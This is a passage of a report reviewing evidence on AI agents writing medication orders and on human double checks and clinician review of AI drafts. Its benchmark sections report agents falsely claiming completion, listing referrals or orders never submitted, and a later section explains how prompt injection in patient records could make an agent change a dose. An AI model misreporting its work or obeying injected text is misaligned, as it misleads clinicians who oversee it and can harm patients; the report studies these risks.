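| Different code, recorded value, medicine or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
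| Average pass rate | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

"Order" here includes referrals, tests and recorded measurements. Of the 28 tasks with changed content in the last column, five had a different medicine and three had a different dose.

Some differences arose because an agent sent an order to the correct server address on some runs and to a more general address on others. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to both addresses on the server software that MedAgentBench uses. The server created the referral at the correct address and rejected it at the general one. In the benchmark, the agent receives the same success message either way.

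An average pass rate can hide inconsistent orders. In the Qwen columns, raising the temperature changed the pass rate by one percentage point, while the number of tasks with inconsistent orders rose from 3 to 10.

Consistency matters because it lets a hospital predict which cases an agent will get wrong. Suppose two agents each handle the same 100 cases several times and get 80 right each time. The first always fails on the same 20, so the hospital can identify those cases and keep them away from it. The second fails on a different 20 each time, so excluding certain types of patient won't prevent its errors, and a doctor who has seen it handle a case well has little reason to trust it with the same case again.

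The study's evidence for this danger is limited. Across the four columns, 38 tasks had orders that changed between runs while the mark stayed the same, and the agent failed all five runs in 36 of them. In the other two it passed every run, and only the wording of a label differed. So these models failed in varying ways, which is less alarming than a capable agent succeeding only some of the time. Both models are also far smaller than the best available. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose them because a hospital could run them on its own hardware, and they accept that a frontier model might show none of this.

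Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably stop a model's text from varying between repeats. The text was identical on every repeat when the machine handled one request at a time, but it varied in 4 of 12 conditions when other requests were running on the same machine, as they would be in a hospital.

### Orders that enter the record

Larger models are also inconsistent, and can complete a task on one run and fail it on another. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 100 long tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on an average run. It completed about 57% at least once in three runs but only 28% all three times, so its success varied between runs on roughly three tasks in ten.

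The tasks come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist answers after reading the record. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls. Unlike MedAgentBench's test EHR, this one stores the agent's orders, and scripts check the record for the right medicine, dose and frequency. Language models grade the agent's reasoning and notes.

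The 26 prescribing tasks involve starting a drug, adjusting a regimen or treating an acute problem. GPT-5.5 succeeded at them 41% of the time, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 28% of the time. Newer models have since superseded both, so these figures describe the agents of early 2026, not current ones.

Each task has almost seven checkpoints on average, and missing one fails the whole task, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% of prescriptions were wrong. If every checkpoint were equally hard and independent of the rest, an overall score of 46% would correspond to passing about 89% of checkpoints. Liu and colleagues found few outright wrong conclusions. Many of GPT-5.5's failures were omissions from an otherwise sensible plan, such as a missing dose, monitoring plan or safety warning. If the agent places the order itself, the patient may go without a blood test that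 a doctor completing a draft might have added.

Wrong conclusions are rare but can be serious. A 69-year-old woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol but still make aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. Claude Opus 4.6 found the relevant records but misread a raised hormone level as a sign of the primary form of the disease, in which the glands also make too little aldosterone. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. She didn't need the drug, which can raise blood pressure, and hers had already reached 164/86. The agent also included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never ordered it.

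*RxEval* (2026) also found errors in inpatient prescribing. It had 16 models choose a specific drug, dose and route at successive points in a hospital stay, and even frontier models made oversights and reasoning errors. The models chose from prepared options and placed no orders, so the result is better evidence about their judgement than about write access.

### MIRA against doctors

An agent called MIRA did much better. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. They built it from GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already outdated when the paper appeared, as The Decoder noted in *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

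MIRA starts with only the patient's main symptom. It interviews a second AI, which plays the patient using the history in the real notes. MIRA also orders tests and receives the results the hospital recorded. It then makes a diagnosis, prescribes, schedules any surgery and admits the patient. Every patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

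Two groups of doctors in Germany worked through 311 of the cases MIRA had handled, using the same information. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and 71.1% for six doctors with mixed experience. Its treatment also met guideline criteria more often than the board-certified doctors' did, by an average of 35 percentage points.

That treatment gap should be discounted somewhat. Ferber and colleagues compared guideline adherence only for patients whom both MIRA and the doctors had diagnosed correctly. MIRA got about 12% of diagnoses wrong, and a wrong diagnosis often leads to a wrong drug, so the comparison leaves out the cases where MIRA's treatment was most likely to be bad. Some of the gap may also come from the simulation itself. For example, MIRA prescribed intravenous fluids for pancreatitis significantly more often than the doctors did,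 but doctors typing into a simulation may skip routine items that they would order for a real patient.

The most direct evidence on medication orders is a review of 468 prescriptions for 56 patients, including medicines the patients already took at home. A board-certified doctor checked every field of each prescription. The dose was wrong in 11 prescriptions (about 1 in 43), the unit in 8 and the route in 15.

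Yet the written dosing instruction was correct in all but one of the 468 prescriptions, so at least ten combined a correct instruction with a wrong number in the dose field. A pharmacist who reads the instruction may notice nothing wrong, but software that calculates from the dose field would use the wrong number. This kind of error matters a great deal for an AI that writes orders, though it barely exists for one that only gives advice.

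A separate safety screen of the 56 patients found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. This is encouraging, but with so few patients, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 5%. The screen did find three duplicated treatments, which the reviewer considered clinically reasonable but badly explained. MIRA's lists also captured only 95.2% of the medicines patients were already taking at home, missing roughly one in 21.

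The simulated patient was easier to work with than real emergency department patients, who forget things and contradict themselves. Its answers matched the documented history about 99% of the time. The researchers also chose only patients whose emergency diagnosis corresponded to their final one, which excluded people first admitted with a quite different diagnosis. They then dropped 26 of 600 candidate cases because essential information was missing. These were reasonable choices for a fair comparison, but patients like those excluded still need orders in live work.

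The simulation also stops at admission, so it doesn't show whether the patient's potassium rises too far overnight, whether the pharmacy has the drug in stock, or whether the agent would stop an antibiotic after a rash. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks under a doctor's review, such as compiling the list of home medicines.

### What kinds of mistake do agents make?

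Ghafouri sorted possible faults in an agent's actions into eight types. Combining these with the failures in the other studies gives six groups that matter for medication orders.

| Failure | Example | Can a reader spot it from the order alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, dose, unit or route | Ten times the intended potassium dose | Often, if the error is large |
| Missing or misread data | Ordering potassium without looking up the latest level | No |
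| Omission | No order for a patient with very low magnesium | No, because there is no order |
| False completion | A note that lists a referral the agent never ordered | No, and the note is misleading |
| Invalid call | A correct order sent to an address that rejects it | No, because the order never arrives |
| Wrong patient | A correct order in someone else's chart | Only by checking it against that patient's condition |

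In most of these groups, the mistake can't be seen from the order alone. These mistakes are also common. Of Ghafouri's 1,260 ordinary runs, 25% broke at least one rule of a strict checking program, mostly through missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and claims to have done something the agent had not submitted. False claims of completion were also the main problem in the action steps that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed in PhysicianBench. Better models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every group Liu and colleagues counted.

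*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models of the GPT-4o generation on treatment plans for four complicated cases. The best plans were correct but incomplete, and some models added unnecessary medicines. Those models only wrote advice and have since been replaced, but incomplete plans were still a leading weakness of GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench.

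Invalid calls look the easiest to eliminate. MIRA's software prevented the model from selecting a laboratory test or route that didn't exist, and the second version of MedAgentBench no longer requires agents to write raw web requests. But an agent can still choose the wrong option from a list of valid ones, as MIRA's 15 wrong routes show.

Wrong-patient errors are the least understood, because the tests give agents little chance to make them. MedAgentBench usually gives the agent the patient's record number. PhysicianBench loads only one patient's record for each task, so the agent has no other patient to confuse with the right one. On a ward, an agent might handle dozens of patients in an hour, and two of them might share a surname. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Klang and colleagues in which clinical agents acted without noticing errors in patient identity.

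### Can hostile text change an order?

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. If a patient's message or a letter from another clinic contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and security researchers have demonstrated it on many kinds of AI system, including some that give medical advice. If an agent has write access to medication orders, prompt injection could cause it to change a patient's dose.

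The tests on medical records are little help in estimating this risk. MedAgentBench, PhysicianBench and the repeated-run study measure performance on ordinary records, without hostile text. Ferber and colleagues made 880 attempts with 11 kinds of manipulative prompt, but they aimed them at the AI that played the patient, to check that it wouldn't reveal the diagnosis. It never did, which makes the simulation more trustworthy, but the result doesn't show whether MIRA itself would resist such prompts.

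Researchers tested whether the way a patient presents could affect MIRA's diagnoses. They ran 80 cases for each of six variations, in which the simulated patient was convinced of being healthy, convinced of having cancer, very anxious, of a different sex, able to speak only German, or able to speak only French. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 1 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop followed the change of sex, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six variations.

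Ferber and colleagues describe this as stable performance, which seems generous because a real drop of several points could easily go undetected with 80 cases. Also, none of the simulated patients was trying to obtain a particular drug, which some real patients will do.

### From test scores to live orders

A poor result in these tests is more informative than a good one. An agent that can't follow a potassium protocol when given the dosing rule and a tidy copy of a record is unlikely to manage on a busy ward, where it also has to handle late results, conflicting notes and colleagues who change the plan. Passing the tests doesn't show that an agent can handle those conditions.

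These scores may underestimate or overestimate how well an agent would perform in a particular hospital. PhysicianBench uses cases that were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so an agent that handles only routine replacements would probably succeed far more often than 41% of the time. MIRA's cases were clearer than the usual mix in an emergency department, so its live results would probably be worse. Changing the model, its tools or the hospital's drug codes could also change either score.

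Rare, severe errors are the hardest to predict because the samples are small. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes potentially severe errors less often than English hospital prescribers (about one per 150 items), a hospital would need about 450 consecutive orders without one. Showing that the agent's rate is below the primary care rate of one in 2,900 would take about 8,700. MIRA's 468 prescriptions are just about enough for the hospital comparison, but the published percentages don't separate slightly wrong doses from dangerous ones.

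A hospital could collect better evidence on its own patients by having an agent prepare orders several times per case, without any of them taking effect. Clinicians would then grade every difference from what staff ordered, including cases where staff ordered something and the agent ordered nothing.

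## Does a second person's check catch medication errors?

The usual safeguard for an agent's order is a check by a person, which hospitals already use for their own staff. Many NHS organisations require two people to check injections, controlled drugs, trial medicines and other high-risk drugs before a patient receives them, according to *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication*. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Johanna Westbrook, a patient safety researcher in Sydney, traces the practice to US hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. She wants hospitals to stop making these checks compulsory. She also worked on several of the main studies, so much of the evidence against double checks comes from one research group.

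### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two nurses each miss 10% of medication errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first nurse misses 100. If those 100 are no harder to spot than the rest, the second nurse misses 10 of them, so 1% of all the errors get past both.

The general rule is:

share missed by both = share the first person misses × share of those that the second person also misses

If the second nurse misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through, which is five times as many.

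In an independent check of a child's antibiotic, the second nurse starts from the original order, looks up the child's weight, and calculates the volume before looking at the syringe. If the first nurse asks a colleague to "check this 4 ml", the colleague hears the first nurse's answer before calculating, which can influence the result.

Two nurses who work separately can still miss the same error. If somebody recorded the child's weight wrongly, both will calculate the same wrong dose. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, note that shared causes such as noise and common mental shortcuts can also lead both people to the same error. Of the 274 Swiss nurses they surveyed, 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check.

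The first nurse may also take less care because a colleague will check the work afterwards, which psychologists call social loafing. If the first nurse now misses 20% of errors and the second misses half of those, 10% get through, the same as with one careful nurse working alone.

### The early trials

A 1992 trial by Kruse and colleagues compared single and double checking on three Australian wards for older patients. One ward switched from double to single checking, one switched from single to double, and the third used double checking throughout. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, the researchers counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two.

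That is a 29% reduction, but it amounts to about one fewer error per 1,160 doses. The researchers also estimated that single checking would save 17 nurse-hours per 1,000 doses, so double checking took about 20 nurse-hours for each recorded error it prevented. The true figure was probably lower, because the researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew that the researchers were counting errors.

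Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies that either compared single with double checks or measured how often nurses did the checks. Of the three they rated as good quality, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

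The positive result came from a Finnish hospital, where observers watched staff give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower when two people checked. The checks were not randomly assigned, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

The good-quality study without a significant link, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in the care of a simulated patient. Among nurses assigned to single checks, 9% caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug. Among pairs, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug. The wrong-drug result makes "no association" seem harsh, but the pairs were checking insulin and the single checkers midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. In some pairs, the second nurse rushed the first or wrongly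 reassured them when they raised a concern.

In a trial of 5,238 insulin injections, double checks seemed to cut the odds of an error by 28%, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. The researchers also counted errors by anonymous self-report in the double-check group and from medical records in the other group, which probably made double checks look more effective than they were.

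### What nurses do on the ward

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent trained observers to nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital instead of relying on self-reports. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared each dose with the patient's chart.

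Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1.0%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%.

The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and ward conditions, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. That interval runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The comparison group had only 231 doses, and some of those had a partial check. The signatures suggest that nurses followed the double-checking policy almost every time, but the study detected no effect on errors.

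These error rates are more than 200 times those in the 1992 trial. The patients, drugs and definitions all differed, but much of the gap probably comes from counting errors by watching nurses instead of relying on reports.

For the other 1,577 doses, mostly creams, vitamins and tablets, double checks were optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming doesn't make a check worthless. A colleague probably pays more attention when a nurse asks for help with an odd-looking calculation than when the nurse needs another routine signature. But nurses were also more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and the adjustment may not have removed all such differences.

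### Do independent checks work better?

Because real independent checks were so rare, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues tested them in a simulation study, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026). In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes as the first or second checker in an independent pair. There were 640 chances to catch an error.

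| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught by independent pairs | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The last column applies the rule above, assuming that both nurses in a pair catch errors as often as the average nurse in that row does alone. One nurse missed about 34% of errors, so two independent checks would have missed about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. In pairs, experienced nurses came close to the rate expected from independent checks, while less experienced nurses did no better than they did alone. Pairs may have mixed the two groups, so the expected figures for each group are rough.

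Part of the explanation is social loafing. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. Westbrook's later article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe one nurse's own performance within a pair, because the table shows that pairs as a whole caught more.

Independent checks therefore catch more errors, but they take about five minutes longer per set of medicines. These nurses also knew they were in a study, and researchers had set up the second check for them. The nurses said such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

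### Why nurses skip or shorten checks

Nurses skip double-checks mostly for practical reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip them when they are busy or interrupted, when the medicine seems safe, or when no colleague is free. Junior nurses also hesitate to ask senior nurses to check, because they don't want to seem to be questioning them.

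Nurses skip some parts of the check more than others. In a British children's hospital, they double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. An independent answer is most valuable at that step, which also takes the most effort. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

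Training doesn't reliably get nurses to do second checks. A Malaysian neonatal unit gave its nurses lectures, feedback, posters and a standard procedure, but checks of dose calculations fell from 79% of doses to 5%. The researchers blamed a shortage of colleagues free to do the checks. In a US rehabilitation unit, stickers for the second nurse to sign raised documented insulin checks from 35% to 72%, though a signature doesn't show whether that nurse calculated anything.

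Records can similarly mislead researchers who use them to measure the benefit. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found omitted antibiotic doses on 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and on 27 of 192 others. They describe this as preventing 30% of omissions, but the risk ratio is 0.30, so omissions were about 70% less common. This may overstate the benefit, because they identified both the checks and the omissions from nurses' paperwork. A nurse who carefully stamps the double check is probably also more careful to record each dose, so some of the "omitted" doses may have been given but not recorded.

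### When is a double check worth it?

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, defends double checks for certain high-alert medicines. Its article *Independent Double Checks* calls them worth the effort "if used judiciously and properly". In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, ISMP accepts that Koyama and colleagues had few good studies to work with, but says this is no reason for hospitals to abandon the checks.

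There is a reasonable case for having a second person check medications independently. Most studies tested primed checks, in which the second person already knows the first person's result, or didn't say which kind they tested, so they can't show that independent checks fail. They were also too small to detect an effect on rare disasters, such as a tenfold overdose of insulin, and preventing a few of those could justify a lot of routine checking. At a US children's hospital, staff who began double-checking infusion pump settings caught four programming errors in about six months.

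The critics' best evidence comes from a US paediatric intensive care unit that replaced independent double checks with single checks for high-risk medicines. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024), by Konwinski and colleagues, covers about 38,000 doses over 40 months and finds no increase in reported medication events, deaths or length of stay. Reported events are a poor measure of errors, and deaths have many causes, so a small increase in harm could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would have shown up.

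The other objection to double checks is the time they take. In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which comes to 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. ISRCTN's *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026) estimates the cost to the NHS at between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. That page registers a study at three NHS trusts of whether wards can safely cut back routine double checks. The study is due to finish in April 2028.

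Nurses mostly want to keep double checks. In the Swiss survey, 92% thought the added safety justified the resources, while 28% said the check was often a superficial routine. Both views can be right if the check works well at some times and badly at others. On this evidence, a hospital should keep independent checks for a short list of dangerous medicines, give staff time to do them, and let nurses ask for a second opinion on anything else.

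### Are pharmacists better checkers?

Pharmacist verification is also partly primed, because the pharmacist reads a finished order. But pharmacists often look up or recalculate the dose, which makes that part of the check independent. Their training differs from that of prescribers, so they are less likely than a second doctor to make the same mistakes as the first.

The share of prescribing errors they intercept is hard to estimate, and England has no national figure. The 88.3% in the Korean reports includes errors that patients caught, and is probably too high anyway because errors that nobody noticed weren't reported.

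Pharmacists also make errors. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) describes a study in which community pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting collection and found errors in 4.2%. These errors remained after the normal process, so the figure doesn't show the share of errors that process catches. ISMP Canada recommends that two members of pharmacy staff independently check high-alert medicines, but notes that some hospitals have only one pharmacist on duty at night and at weekends.

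Pharmacists are most likely to miss errors that don't show in the order itself, such as a plausible order in the wrong patient's chart or one that the doctor never wrote.

Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues surveyed 89 Italian units for *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) and found that 36% had no second check of prescriptions. Only one unit used a pharmacist for the check, and only for high-alert drugs. The check was missing in 37% of units that reported five or more errors a year and in 35% of those that reported fewer. We can infer little about safety from this, because units with electronic reporting systems also reported more errors, presumably by recording more of the errors that occurred.

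A hospital might want to release low-risk orders without pharmacist review so that pharmacists can concentrate on dangerous ones. The rate of extra errors would be the prescriber's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that pharmacists would have caught. If pharmacists caught half, releasing every hospital order unreviewed would let through one extra potentially severe error per 300 items, at the English rate of one per 150. At the primary care rate, it would be one per 5,800. The case for releasing an order therefore depends heavily on whether it is low-risk.

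A "low-risk" label isn't always reliable. Among the Sydney doses for which double checks were optional, 6.8% had errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 11.5% of those that required a check. These were errors in giving medicines, not in prescribing them, but they suggest that a "low-risk" list needs testing before anyone removes a check. A hospital could test its list by releasing a random half of the listed orders without review and having pharmacists review the other half before release. Researchers would need to look for errors in both halves in the same way, or the unreviewed orders would look safer only because nobody had examined them.

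### Checking an agent's draft

A clinician who opens an agent's finished draft is doing a primed check, so the findings from the Sydney wards suggest that this review may add little. They don't measure what a doctor would catch, though. A doctor knows more about why the patient needs the drug than a nurse checking a syringe does, and doesn't risk offending a senior colleague by disagreeing with software. Experiments with clinicians reviewing AI output are better evidence of what a doctor would catch.

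A hospital could make the check independent by hiding the agent's draft until the doctor has entered a drug and dose, and then showing any difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar system for nurses, in which each nurse enters a calculation separately and the software flags discrepancies. Hiding the draft would remove most of the time saved by having an agent write it, so it makes sense mainly for high-alert medicines. Alternatively, the doctor could prescribe first and the agent could work out its own answer without seeing the doctor's. That keeps the two answers separate and takes no extra time unless they disagree.

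Neither arrangement helps if the record is wrong. An agent and a doctor who rely on the same outdated weight will agree on the wrong dose, and their agreement will make that dose look safer. For a drug whose dose depends heavily on weight, someone has to weigh the patient again.

Adding more people doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 10% of an agent's errors. If their misses are unrelated, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if their misses are related, so that the pharmacist and the nurse each miss half of the errors that reach them, 25 in 1,000 get through. Before relying on a chain of checks to justify wider write access, a hospital should plant errors in simulated orders and count how many get past every check.

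## Can clinicians review AI-drafted orders fast enough and well enough?

When researchers planted errors in work that clinicians do with help from software, the clinicians usually went along with the software's mistakes. Hospitals also have to consider whether reviewers have enough time, because a doctor who would find an error in five minutes may miss it in 20 seconds.

### What do reviewers miss?

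*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to order review. In it, 120 Australian medical students prescribed from ready-made lists of medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, for example because of its dose or an interaction. Some scenarios had no warning software. In others, the software either flagged the dangerous medicine or missed it and flagged a safe one.

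| Software support | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students had a drug reference on screen, and the researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check. Interruptions and longer scenarios made no clear difference.

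If students always behaved this way, those with software would miss fewer errors overall than those without it, unless the software failed on more than about 59% of the dangerous medicines. The software can therefore be useful despite automation bias, but the bias makes people bad at catching the software's own failures. Hospitals ask doctors to catch this kind of failure when they sign an agent's draft.

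Practising doctors also missed most errors in AI-drafted replies to patients in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors: a misspelt medicine name, outdated Covid vaccine advice, a missed possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

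Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The gap appeared even though only about 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

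In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the doctors had the right answer 48 times before seeing the AI's answer. They kept it 31 times, and they corrected none of their 44 wrong answers. Seeing the AI's wrong answers therefore reduced their accuracy on these decisions from 52% to 34%.

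Evidence from live use is slightly better. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes. A panel of doctors judged 115 of 1,469 responses potentially harmful, most often because of an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these and partly adopted 42, so 58% affected the final record. Follow-up found that no patients were harmed as a result. The AI also helped clinicians remove a risk from their own notes in 118 encounters, so the clinics may well have been safer with it.

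In the real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who received a chatbot's assessments from other doctors' notes. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have noticed.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

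Suppose that 80% of an agent's wrong drafts look odd to a reviewer, and so do 5% of its correct ones, perhaps because the patient needs an unusual dose. If 10% of all drafts are wrong, about two in three odd-looking drafts contain an error. If only 0.1% are wrong, about one in 60 does. A reviewer who keeps investigating and finding nothing will reasonably start to require stronger evidence before investigating, and will then miss some real errors.

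*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about. Checking a reliable agent's orders rarely turns up an error, so a busy doctor may be tempted to skip it.

Biro and colleagues suspected that this happened in their experiment, because most of the drafts were sound. They couldn't test it because they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography study that first gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy was 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% when it was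 right. For the most experienced readers, it was 45.5% and 82.3%. Every group saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much they contributed, but it suggests that hospitals should give review work to experienced staff.

A loss of vigilance can cancel out an improvement in the agent. The share of drafts that are wrong and still get through is:

share wrong × share of wrong drafts that the reviewer misses

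If 1% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, 0.4% of all drafts are wrong and get through. If the agent improves so that only 0.5% are wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of those, the result is still 0.4%. But once fewer than 0.4% of drafts are wrong, patients are better off than before even if the reviewer catches nothing.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per AI-written draft that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 per draft they didn't use. Clinicians probably rejected many of the obviously bad drafts. But subtle reasoning errors, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used.

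### How long does a review take?

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed two junior pharmacists in Shanghai as they reviewed 213 past prescriptions. The pharmacists took an average of 2.33 minutes per prescription without AI and 1.12 minutes with it. The prescriptions listed about two medicines each, so the pharmacists spent roughly 65 seconds per medicine without AI and 31 seconds with it.

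Many pharmacists don't have that long. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* describes daily workloads in China of hundreds to thousands of prescriptions. A pharmacist who reviews 1,000 in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each.

Pharmacists tend to make more errors on shifts when they verify more orders. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* reports a study that found 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. Part of this rise is expected, because more orders give more chances for error. Errors rose about fourfold from the lightest shifts to the heaviest, while orders per pharmacist rose perhaps threefold, so the error rate per order may have risen only modestly. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*,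 which appears to describe the same study, counted errors from voluntary reports, which staff may be less likely to file on a hectic shift.

Prescribing accuracy may depend less on workload. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* found no close link between how much doctors at a Chinese women's and children's hospital prescribed and how often they erred. But those doctors were making their own decisions, so the finding may not apply to someone checking hundreds of finished drafts, who can speed up by looking less carefully.

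Time pressure may also make errors worse without making them more common. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for an AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). That share was the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. A larger error in a drug dose could matter a great deal.

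Fixing a bad draft also takes time. A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save. Orders are shorter and more structured than messages, so they should be quicker to correct, but the doctor still has to work out the right order.

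### An illustrative day with 600 drafts

Suppose an agent drafts 600 orders a day for one reviewer, who spends 45 seconds on each. That is between the two Shanghai times per medicine. The reviewer needs 7.5 hours, which is a full shift without breaks, phone calls or corrections. If 1% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the day looks like this:

- 600 × 1% = 6 wrong drafts
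- 6 × 60% = 3.6 caught
- 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 signed by mistake

So two or three wrong orders get past the reviewer every day, or nearly 900 a year.

A catch rate of 60% looks optimistic. In the studies above that report a percentage, clinicians resisted between about 22% and 42% of the software's errors. At those rates, three to five wrong orders would get through each day. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected other published rates for people checking documents in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, which Fox and colleagues consider an easier task.

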